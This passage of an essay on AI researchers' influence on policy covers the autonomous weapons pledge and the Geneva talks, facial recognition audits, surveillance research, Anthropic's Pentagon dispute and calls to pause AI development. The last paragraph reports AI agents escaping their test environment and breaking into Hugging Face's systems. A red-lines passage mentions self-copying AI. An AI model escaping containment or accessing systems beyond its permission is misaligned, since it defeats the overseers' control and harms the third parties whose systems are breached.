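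Nobody enforces the pledge, and it has come under strain. Google DeepMind signed it, but in February 2025 its owner, Google, dropped a promise not to build AI for weapons from its published principles. Musk signed as an individual. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (2026) reported that two of his companies, SpaceX and xAI, had entered a secretive contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms. According to The Decoder, the later phases involve finding and attacking targets. This breaks the pledge only if the swarms would kill without a person's authorisation, but it differs greatly from the warning against "new tools for killing people" that Musk signed in 2015. Other companies have kept limits of this kind, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026 was partly about them.

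### The case for better-behaved machines

Ronald Arkin, who directed the Mobile Robot Laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology, was as troubled by civilian deaths as the signatories but drew nearly the opposite conclusion. Arkin (2015) argued that soldiers have killed civilians for millennia and that machines might eventually do better because the human standard is so low.

A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire when a target's identity is unclear. It doesn't get angry or want revenge. It can combine information from many sensors faster than a person can, and it could record crimes by the soldiers beside it. Arkin also hoped that machines would avoid "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already expect. He cited it as one reason the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people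 on board in 1988.

Arkin did not want armies to deploy such machines soon or widely. He suggested narrow missions, such as clearing rooms or guarding the demilitarised zone between the Koreas. The machines would work alongside soldiers, in wars between states where few civilians are near, and humans would be able to override them. He preferred a moratorium to a ban, though in IEEE Spectrum's *Warfighting Robots Could Reduce Civilian Casualties* he admitted that even a moratorium was hard to imagine.

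Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist, doubted that a machine could tell whom it was allowed to shoot. In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, he compared a computer program to a knitting pattern and argued that nobody has a definition of a civilian precise enough to write into a program. Machine learning has weakened this objection, because engineers can now train a system on examples instead of writing the definition. But they then face the problem of knowing what the system has learned.

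Arkin told colleagues that if they thought robots could never outperform soldiers, even in narrow situations, they must think artificial intelligence is unattainable. This doesn't follow. A machine might perform very well and still be unfit to use, because nobody could confirm beforehand how it would behave in a town unlike any in its training data. The humanitarian benefit also depends on the army using the robot, since a commander can set it either to hold fire when in doubt or to shoot.

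### What technical knowledge added

The letters gave diplomats a reason for alarm, but a treaty also has to define the weapons it covers. A News explains that an autonomous weapon is usually defined by what it does, not by what it looks like. This definition therefore excludes many military drones and includes some weapons that do not use AI.

A Pentagon directive had already defined autonomous weapons in much the same way in November 2012, nearly three years before the AI researchers' open letter. It required weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Paul Scharre, a former soldier, led the working group that drafted the directive.

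The definition also covers weapons that navies have used for decades. The Arms Control Association's *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* gives the example of Phalanx, a ship's gun that can fire at incoming missiles without a person pressing the button. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, Arkin also named Israel's Harpy, which flies over an area looking for radar signals and dives on the source. This is why the 2015 letter asked for a ban only on "offensive" weapons.

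Researchers have since proposed finer distinctions. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025), Simmons-Edler singles out weapons that use modern AI for targeting or battlefield decisions, because they bring risks that older automatic weapons do not. In an earlier paper, summarised by Fujimoto and Benz, Simmons-Edler and colleagues asked states to agree on levels of autonomy and to be more open about what they plan to deploy.

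The most important of these risks comes from how the software learns. Engineers show a target recogniser thousands of labelled pictures, adjust it until it labels them correctly, then test it on pictures it has not seen. A good score shows that it works on similar pictures, but gives very little evidence of how it will handle fog, a new paint scheme, a tractor towing a pipe, or an enemy who has studied the software to fool it. The recogniser will usually still give an answer in these cases, and may do so with high confidence.

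Scharre (2018) called machine intelligence "brittle" and pointed out that many machines can repeat the same failure. If 1,000 soldiers each have a 1% chance of misidentifying a vehicle, about ten will get it wrong, and the others may notice. If 1,000 drones run the same software and meet a vehicle that the software misidentifies, all of them may fire. Both groups might average the same number of errors over many battles, but the drones would make far more in their worst battle.

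Engineers can also make "human control" more precise. A person may approve each attack, or may watch the weapon and have the power to stop it. That power is useful only if there is time to use it. A missile that flies at 300 metres a second and appears three kilometres away will hit a ship in ten seconds, so the sailor supervising a Phalanx gun has little to decide once the fighting starts. Control then depends on limits set in advance, such as the kind of target, the area and the time. A commander can know roughly what a weapon will find if it is released over two square kilometres of open sea for 20 minutes, but not if it is released over a province for a day.

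Designers must also decide whether a drone that loses its radio link to jamming should give up or carry on and attack. Scharre calls these options fail-safe and fail-deadly. An army whose opponent jams every signal has a strong reason to choose fail-deadly.

Human supervision doesn't always prevent deadly mistakes. In one of Scharre's examples, American Patriot missile batteries in Iraq shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, killing three airmen, even though crews were supervising the batteries.

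### Thirteen years in Geneva

Autonomous weapons became an international issue around 2012, according to Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016). CCW states agreed in 2013 to discuss them and held their first meeting in 2014 and their second in April 2015. The open letter came out in July 2015. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher who helped organise it, told Communications of the ACM (2015) that he wanted to "help move the UN talks along".

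In December 2016 the member states unanimously agreed to begin formal discussions. By August 2017, 19 of them had called for a ban, and by April 2018, according to Conn, 26 countries, including China, supported some kind of ban. China had said, however, that it wanted to ban only the use of such weapons, not their development.

In 2019 the states adopted 11 guiding principles. Under these, the laws of war apply in full, people remain responsible because they cannot transfer accountability to a machine, and states should assess the risks, including the risk that terrorists acquire the weapons. The principles are sensible, but they don't require states to do anything new.

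Frustrated governments turned to the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough. In December 2023 the Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4. It mainly asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views, and the United States voted for it. In October 2026, 163 states in the Assembly's First Committee, where every member has a seat, backed a stronger text that called for negotiations. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026), the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea cast the five votes against it.

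In September 2026 nearly 130 countries in the expert group agreed on a text defining the weapons and on elements that a future agreement could contain, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). They left open whether a future agreement would be binding.

The CCW's review conference took up that question in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. António Guterres, the Secretary-General, wanted a binding agreement by the end of the year. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations to produce a treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). Roughly 100 states spoke in favour of a treaty. Ukraine has more to lose from limits on drones than most countries, but *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів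 в ООН* (2026), an article from the Ukrainian outlet LB.ua, lists it among the countries that supported a binding protocol or were open to one.

Russia drew out the talks and resisted stricter limits, and the United States also opposed a mandate to negotiate binding rules. After the attempt to secure that mandate failed, the states agreed that their experts would spend 2027 and 2028 trying "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument on autonomous weapons. In 2028 the experts will recommend whether it should be binding.

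Reactions to the mandate depended on what people had hoped for. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called it a significant step forward (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, stressed that a binding treaty was still possible, A News reported. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Max Tegmark complained that states had agreed it was enough "to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year" (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*).

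### How one state can stop 127

The CCW's 128 member states decide by consensus in practice. The chair proposes a text, and it passes if no state formally objects. A government can also weaken a text by threatening to object, or use up time on procedure. In November, procedural disputes prevented the conference from carrying out the formal review of the Convention for which it had met. The new mandate keeps the consensus rule, so Russia or the United States can block a binding text again in 2028.

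Any rule adopted by consensus has the advantage of the major military powers' consent. But governments that lost patience with the CCW have worked with campaigners to negotiate bans outside it, on landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. The mine ban still changed what most other countries did for a long time, although Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice in 2025 that they would leave it because they feared Russia.

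Stop Killer Robots has named the General Assembly as a possible place to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. With more than 160 votes, the treaty would probably pass, but it would not bind the states that voted against it, including the two that the signatories of the 2015 open letter would most have wanted to restrain.

### The 2015 predictions and the battlefield

The signatories were right that these weapons would be feasible within years. A limited form, the Harpy, had already existed for about two decades when they signed the letter.

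Both sides in Ukraine have built small drones by the million, close to the cheap mass production that the letter described, but people fly most of them. Many newer models have software that keeps the drone on course after a pilot has picked the target, so jamming no longer protects the target in the last few hundred metres. This software doesn't make the drone an autonomous weapon under the letter's definition, because a human still chose what to hit.

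Evidence that machines have chosen human targets is weaker. A UN panel of experts reported in 2021 that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones in Libya could attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish that a drone had selected and killed anyone by itself, and the manufacturer denied that its product worked that way. In 2023 a Ukrainian company, Saker, said its drones had carried out some attacks without a human operator. The Associated Press, in a report on the November conference carried by the Los Angeles Times, cited activists as saying that such drones had been used in some conflicts, and added that nobody had deployed them widely.

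This uncertainty will probably last. The difference between a drone that needs human permission to attack and one that doesn't may be a software setting. Wreckage seldom shows which setting the crew chose, and armies have little reason to disclose it.

The prediction of an arms race looks sound. The Pentagon is paying companies to compete over drone swarms, and in November 2026 North Korea boasted of an AI-enabled torpedo system. Autonomous weapons were also predicted to reach terrorists and warlords. There is no confirmed case of this yet, although armed groups do use ordinary drones, and in late 2026 the UN human rights office still described that spread as a future danger.

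The letter was less accurate about the cause. Its signatories expected a major power to push ahead and others to follow. Instead, much of the development came from Ukraine, a smaller country under attack, which used parts that anyone could buy, so a pledge by leading laboratories could not have prevented it.

### Why blinding lasers were easier

The 2015 signatories mentioned an encouraging precedent, the treaty on blinding laser weapons, which they said most physicists had supported. CCW member states adopted it in October 1995 under the same consensus rule, before any army had used such a weapon on a large scale. It bans the use and transfer of lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. The United States, Russia and China all later joined.

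Efforts to ban blinding laser weapons began in 1986, when Sweden and Switzerland raised the issue. Between 1989 and 1991, the Red Cross held meetings where specialists in lasers, eye injuries and military law worked out what the weapons would do and how a ban might be worded. In 1995 Human Rights Watch published details of American laser programmes. The Pentagon had resisted a ban, but it changed its policy that September, and within weeks countries adopted a protocol banning the weapons' use.

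Conditions in 1995 differed from those in 2026 in several ways. The ban on blinding lasers was narrow. Armies kept the lasers they valued most, which measure distances and guide bombs, and the protocol does not forbid blinding that happens as a side effect of using them. Armies lost little by giving up deliberate blinding, because soldiers had other ways to stop an enemy. The injury was also easy to picture, and inflicting it was difficult to justify.

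Unlike a blinding laser, autonomy is a capability that armies could add to almost any weapon, and jamming makes it more valuable every year. An inspector could recognise a laser designed to blind people, but would struggle to recognise an autonomous drone by looking at it. Politics had also changed since 1995, when Washington and Moscow were on fairly good terms and neither was fighting a war that depended on blinding lasers.

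The comparison suggests that a narrower ban would have a better chance. The Red Cross wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that directly target people or whose effects nobody can predict, and to restrict the rest. The ban on targeting people is closest to the laser protocol, because it covers a particular use that many people find repugnant and would leave missile defence alone. States would still give up much more by accepting it than they did with the ban on blinding lasers, because soldiers are the main targets in a trench war.

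### Scientists, campaigners and credit

One reading of this history is that AI researchers got autonomous weapons onto the international agenda but could not persuade the major powers to accept rules. Another is that campaigners and the Red Cross got the issue there, and the scientists added prestige.

CCW states had already held two meetings on autonomous weapons before the open letter appeared, and Human Rights Watch had been working on the issue since 2012, so the letter did not start the process. It did bring publicity, and Stop Killer Robots recorded strong interest from the press. Tegmark told one outlet that "the AI experts who are building the technology" wanted nothing to do with the weapons, a statement that would have had less effect coming from a lawyer or a bishop. Seventeen months after the letter, the states agreed to begin formal talks. The letter may have helped, but campaigners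 and friendly governments were also pressing for this step.

The second reading needs one correction, because some scientists worked on the issue before the campaigners did. Sharkey was writing about robots and war in a technical journal by 2008. In 2009 he and three other academics, among them a physicist, founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which later helped to start the campaign. This small group worked on the subject for years, learned the law and the diplomacy, and probably did more to get it onto the agenda than the thousands who signed the 2015 open letter, most of whom did nothing further.

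Technical knowledge also entered the talks through official channels. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, published Arkin's and Scharre's views in a volume of expert opinions, alongside those of a lawyer and an ethicist. The diplomat who chaired the first formal expert meetings wrote the introduction. Government experts have since agreed on what an autonomous weapon is, which would have been hard without engineers, whoever employed those engineers.

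No major military power has accepted a binding limit on autonomous weapons because researchers asked for one. The United States has moved away from such limits since 2023, and its most detailed policy on them began inside the Pentagon before researchers' open letters.

Researchers who want to influence the instrument due in 2028 will need access to the negotiations. Stop Killer Robots complained that the November conference shut civil society and observers out of many discussions. An engineer on a government's delegation could still explain why a clause on "predictable" weapons needs a test and what the test should measure.

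## Did warnings about surveillance produce rules?

Researchers who worried about face-recognition software could measure some of its harm because companies were already selling it, whereas opponents of autonomous weapons had to describe a harm that nobody could yet measure. In tests called audits, the researchers ran the software on a known set of faces, counted the mistakes and published the results, naming the companies.

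### Gender Shades

In spring 2017 Joy Buolamwini of the MIT Media Lab and Timnit Gebru of Microsoft Research tested three commercial programs that guess whether a face belongs to a man or a woman. Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company behind Face++ sold them. About 80% of the people in one existing collection of test faces and 86% in the other had lighter skin, so for *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) they assembled their own from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These parliaments have many women, and their members' skin ranges from very dark to very light. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on a standard six-point scale.

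| Share of faces misclassified | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

Testing on the older collections would have hidden most of this. In one of them, only 4.4% of the people were darker-skinned women, while 59.4% were lighter-skinned men. If IBM's program had erred on each group there as often as it did in Buolamwini and Gebru's test, its overall error rate would have been about 5%, less than half of what they measured.

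The European portraits were generally sharper than the African ones, so Buolamwini and Gebru checked whether photo quality explained the gap. They looked at South Africa alone, where the pictures were good and the members varied in skin colour, and found the same pattern. All of Microsoft's errors there were on darker-skinned women.

### What companies and cities did next

The three companies received the results in December 2017, and the New York Times published them with the companies' names in February 2018. All three released new versions within about six months. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018. Error rates on darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Microsoft had almost closed the gap between its best and worst groups, while IBM had only halved its gap, to about 17 points.

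The follow-up audit also covered two companies that the 2018 audit had not named. Amazon's program misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women, and the program from Kairos, a small American firm, misclassified 22.5%. Neither made any mistakes on lighter-skinned men. This is fairly good evidence that naming companies works, because the unnamed companies' error rates were similar to those of the named ones a year earlier. The evidence would be stronger if someone had also tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, to show whether they had been improving.

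Amazon objected that guessing a person's sex is a different task from recognising who they are, which is what police want. The objection was fair, but recognition programs turned out to have racial disparities too. In December 2019 NIST, the US standards institute, reported on 189 of them. They wrongly matched photographs of two different people 10 to 100 times more often for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the program.

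In May 2019, San Francisco became the first American city to ban its own departments from using facial recognition. Somerville and Oakland followed that year, and Boston and Portland, Oregon, in 2020. In June 2020, IBM left the business, Microsoft said it would not sell the software to American police until Congress regulated it, and Amazon suspended police use for a year and later extended the suspension indefinitely.

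Before the companies withdrew, shareholders and civil rights groups had cited the audits in letters to Amazon and other suppliers, and Kamala Harris, then a senator, had cited them in letters to federal agencies. But *Gender Shades* came out more than two years before the withdrawals, while IBM made its announcement only two weeks after the police killing of George Floyd. The protests probably decided the timing, but the audits had already given executives a well-documented reason to stop.

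### When the errors fall

If the complaint about a surveillance program is that it makes mistakes, the company can resolve it by fixing the program. The objection to being watched doesn't depend on mistakes, and a perfect system would be worse on this count because it would follow everyone without fail.

In 2021 Virginia's legislature barred local police from using facial recognition without its specific permission. In 2022 it replaced that rule with one that lets police use programs that score at least 98% in NIST's tests and address the auditors' complaint by performing about equally well across races, skin tones and sexes.

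Something similar happened in London, where the Metropolitan Police park vans with cameras in busy streets and use software to compare each passing face with a list of wanted people. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between ethnic groups at the setting the force uses, and the force resumed its deployments. It reported scanning more than three million faces in the year to September 2025, with ten false alerts. That leaves little basis for objecting to false alerts, but the police still scanned the faces of millions of people who were not suspected of anything.

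Fixing errors can even add to the intrusion on privacy. IBM responded to the criticism partly by building a more varied collection of faces from photographs that people had posted on Flickr without knowing that a company would use them this way. The auditors warned that closing the gaps in accuracy would not reduce the threat to privacy.

Still, accuracy was worth arguing about. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a shoplifting he had nothing to do with, after software matched his driving licence photograph to a blurry video. The city settled his lawsuit in 2024 and agreed that its officers would not arrest anyone based on a face match alone. Evidence about errors seems good at producing rules about how police use a tool, but it is much less effective at preventing them from using it at all.

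### Where the rules stand

The EU's AI Act has the strongest general rule. Since 2 February 2025 it has forbidden police to use live facial recognition in public places, with three exceptions. They may use it to look for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. A country must first pass its own law allowing these uses, and a court or independent authority must approve each one, though in an emergency police can start and request approval within 24 hours. The Act also forbids building face databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet, which is how the American firm Clearview AI built its database.

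The European Parliament voted in 2023 for a ban without these exceptions, but national governments insisted on them. The Act's preamble gives two reasons for the ban: errors can lead to discrimination, and scanning crowds makes people feel constantly watched. The second reason matters because it still supports the ban if the software becomes more accurate.

The EU AI Act sets lighter rules for police who search recorded footage afterwards than for police who use facial recognition live. In March 2025 Hungary's parliament let police use facial recognition to identify people who attended banned events, including Pride marches. Attending a banned event is a minor offence and is not on the Act's list of serious crimes. Legal scholars argued that the Hungarian law broke the Act, since police could identify marchers almost as quickly as with a live system.

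American rules on facial recognition are local, and some have been loosened or have expired. New Orleans banned the technology in 2020 and allowed it again for violent crimes in 2022. In 2025 the Washington Post revealed that officers there had been receiving live alerts from a private camera network, which the city's rules did not permit. San Francisco has kept its ban, but officers there and in Austin, Texas, have asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them. A California law that banned facial recognition on police body cameras expired at the start of 2023. Congress has not passed the federal law that Microsoft said it was waiting for.

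Meanwhile, police use of facial recognition has spread. The British government said in January 2026 that it would increase the number of camera vans from ten to 50. American immigration officers have been able to scan people's faces in the street with a phone app since 2025. Researchers' warnings have contributed to real rules, which the campaign against autonomous weapons had still not done after the November 2026 talks in Geneva. But the rules cover only a small part of how police use facial recognition.

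### The field that supplies the technology

Buolamwini and Gebru belong to the same broad field as the people who built the programs they tested. A few well-known critics of surveillance come from computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images, but a very large amount of the field's research is used for surveillance.

In *The Surveillance AI Pipeline*, Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues (2023) tried to measure how much computer vision research contributes to surveillance. *Nature* published a version in 2025. They collected more than 19,000 papers from the field's leading conference between 1990 and 2020, and more than 23,000 patents that cited them. They counted a patent as a surveillance patent if it contained any word from a list of indicators. Six researchers also read 100 of the papers and 100 of the patents line by line.

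Surveillance patents cited more than five times as many of the field's papers from the 2010s as from the 1990s. This was partly because the number of papers cited by any kind of patent more than tripled. The share of those papers cited by a surveillance patent also rose, from half to 79%. The United States and China produced far more of the papers cited by surveillance patents than any other country.

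This work extended well beyond a few specialist laboratories. Of the institutions with at least ten papers cited in patents, 74% had most of those papers cited in surveillance patents, as did 83% of countries. In the documents the team read closely, 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents extracted data about people, according to Nature Asia's (2025) summary of the published study. The wording often obscured this. Many papers refer only to detecting "objects", a word that some define to include human bodies. One paper never mentioned people in its text, but a figure had the label "person" in tiny print.

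A citation in a patent proves less than these numbers suggest. It shows that the inventor or the patent examiner thought the paper relevant to the invention. It doesn't show that the invention depended on the paper, that anyone built it, or that a police force bought it. Most patents never become products. Lawyers also list as many uses as they can think of to make a patent cover more, so a patent on a device that counts a shop's customers may mention surveillance in passing. The category "data about people" also includes the data a car needs to brake for a pedestrian.

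The method also misses cases. Kalluri and colleagues estimate that their data caught about 78% of the real links between papers and patents, and secret systems leave no patents. Their larger conclusion, that surveillance is a normal use of computer vision and not an abuse by a few outsiders, still holds up reasonably well. Lawyers' habits alone are unlikely to explain a rise from 50% to 79% unless those habits changed a great deal in 20 years.

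Researchers can't easily prevent surveillance by choosing harmless projects, because a better way to detect pedestrians is useful to police as well as carmakers. Governments can hardly forbid the research, so they have to regulate what people do with it, as the EU has.

### Refusing to build

Researchers can also influence policy by refusing the work. In 2017 the Pentagon began Project Maven, which used AI to pick out people and vehicles in drone footage, and Google took a contract to help. In April 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter saying the company should not be in the business of war. About a dozen resigned. That June Google said it would not renew the contract, and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms.

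The employees' success over managers proved less clear than it had looked for the first few years. Maven carried on with other suppliers and grew into one of the American military's main AI systems, run by the software company Palantir. In February 2025 Google dropped its promises on both weapons and surveillance. That December the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, which gives its staff access to commercial chatbots, starting with Google's Gemini.

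Anthropic was already supplying its model, Claude, for classified military work when the Pentagon asked it to accept "any lawful use". Anthropic's chief executive refused in February 2026. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) said the company would keep its bans on mass surveillance inside the United States and on fully autonomous weapons.

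The chief executive objected to the two uses for different reasons. On weapons, Amodei argued that today's models are not reliable enough, but said that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence and offered to help improve them. That objection would no longer apply if the models became reliable. On surveillance, he objected to the watching itself. American agencies can legally buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but AI can automatically combine them into a picture of each person's life, for a whole population. "Any lawful use" therefore gives little protection where legal limits depended on nobody having time to read everything.

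Researchers elsewhere took Anthropic's side. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 100 Google workers wrote to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, asking for similar limits on Gemini. Employees of OpenAI and Google later supported Anthropic in court.

### The government's response and the courts

The government responded on 27 February and 3 March. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), President Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, told every federal agency to stop using its products permanently, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even on civilian work. Amodei said the government had never before applied the label to an American company.

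Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company in March and again in August, when she called the government's actions "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. She found that officials had wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising them.

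The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., however, refused in the spring to suspend the label while the case went on. It weighed financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the military gets AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. On 25 September it upheld the label by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not do work the military considered authorised. The majority accepted that the company's intentions might be noble but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law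 does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

Anthropic had put its limits in its contract and also in the model, by training Claude to decline certain tasks. The majority treated that training as part of the reason to distrust the supplier. If the ruling stands, the Pentagon will have a legal ground for excluding companies that build refusals into their products.

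The D.C. Circuit panel's ruling may not stand. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has overturned rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own work and from contractors' work for it, but the California ruling protects Anthropic from the wider ban.

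### Does another supplier step in?

The usual objection to refusing is that somebody else will do the work, and here somebody quickly did. OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified systems within hours of the ban. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that about 90% of its classified work had moved off Claude by 10 September. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports Michael's view that soldiers using Maven preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. Michael has an interest in saying so, but the speed of the move suggests that Claude was not hard to replace. He also thought it had been a mistake to depend on one model. The Pentagon now wants several, so the next company to refuse will be easier to replace.

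The answer is similar for facial recognition. IBM, Microsoft and Amazon were never the main suppliers to the police, and specialists such as NEC, Idemia and Clearview AI kept selling.

The objection is weaker if the replacement supplier sets limits of its own. In July, OpenAI said its Pentagon contracts prohibit mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If those terms are firm, the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI much the same limits it had punished Anthropic for demanding, and Anthropic's stand may have helped make them normal. If they only forbid what the law already forbids, they would not stop an agency from buying people's records and having a model read them. Outsiders can't tell which is true because they can't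 see how the contracts are applied.

A refusal can also matter when it doesn't stop the work. Few people outside intelligence agencies and civil liberties groups had thought much about what AI could do with purchased data until a supplier lost its government business over the issue. Such publicity is of some use to legislators, but passing a law takes much more.

To settle the matter, researchers would need to compare places that had audits, bans or refusals with similar places that did not, and see whether the first group ended up with less surveillance. For facial recognition, they could match cities that passed bans with cities of similar size, crime and politics that did not, and compare the number of face searches before and after. The matching would need care, since cities that ban the software may be those that hardly used it. San Francisco's police, for example, said they had stopped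 testing it in 2017, two years before the ban. The count would also have to include searches that neighbouring forces run on a city's behalf, or a ban would look more effective than it is.

Getting the data is harder. Many police forces keep no public record of their searches, and the Pentagon's use of AI is mostly secret. Virginia's 2022 law is generous to the police, but it requires forces that use facial recognition to publish a report on that use every year. A researcher who wants to know whether warnings reduce surveillance could start by asking other legislatures to require the same reports.

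## Can researchers persuade governments to control the pace of AI development?

Researchers who warn about weapons and surveillance ask governments to restrict particular uses of AI. Those who fear loss of control usually want governments to slow the whole industry down, or at least prepare to, because the danger they describe grows as models become more capable, whoever uses them. By early December 2026 no government had passed a law limiting how fast companies may develop AI.

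The warnings have had other effects, which are easy to confuse. A letter may lead ministers to discuss a danger they had ignored. It may lead companies to make voluntary commitments, which they can later drop. Or it may contribute to a binding law, which also applies to companies that would rather not comply.

### The letters of 2023 and the Bletchley summit

In March 2023, just over a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk signed early, and more than 30,000 people eventually did. Musk launched an AI company, xAI, that July. No leading laboratory announced a pause, and no government imposed one.

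The European Parliament was working on the AI Act when an open letter in March 2023 called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In April, a dozen members replied that they found parts of the letter alarmist but agreed that powerful AI needed serious political attention, and they promised rules for the models behind chatbots. The final Act contains such rules, though ChatGPT's sudden popularity would probably have led to them anyway. The rules govern how companies test and document models, not how fast companies build them.

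Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks a pause in 2023 would have been a mistake. He argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones, so nobody would have known what to do with the extra time. That is a fair objection for laboratory research, but governments could have used the time to hire experts, draft laws and open talks with China, none of which required better models.

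On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people initially signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It contained no specific demands, which probably helped the organisers attract such prominent signatories.

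About a week later Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety. Sunak had met the heads of the three companies six days before the statement came out, so he was already interested. At Bletchley Park that November, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, deliberately or by accident. The *International AI Safety Report* and the British and American testing institutes were also created around this time.

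The strongest measure that autumn was an executive order President Biden issued two days before the summit. It required developers of the largest models to report their training runs and safety tests to the government. The order was binding, but President Trump later revoked it without needing Congress's approval.

At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies voluntarily promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its most severe risks below a set limit. In principle this could slow a company down, but each company sets its own limits. By the third summit, in Paris in February 2025, governments had lost much of their interest in safety. Vice President JD Vance told the delegates that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future of AI, and neither the United States nor Britain signed the closing declaration.

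### Red lines and a ban

Campaigners made more specific demands in 2025. On 22 September, during the UN General Assembly, more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, signed a call for international "red lines" that would prohibit certain AI behaviour, such as systems copying themselves without permission, and certain uses of AI. The signatories wanted governments to agree on the lines and how to enforce them by the end of 2026. Two days later Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to control AI centrally. Less than four weeks before the deadline, governments had reached no such agreement.

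A month later the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The signatories wanted the ban to last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and the public strongly supported it. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. More than 100,000 other people eventually signed too. The heads of the leading AI companies did not, although three of them had signed the 2023 warning about extinction.

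Parts of the public have taken up the cause. American teachers' and actors' unions, several religious groups and the Future of Life Institute support *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). The bill goes further than the 2025 signatories' proposed ban, which could be lifted.

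### What the companies' own staff asked for

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies made their own request in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

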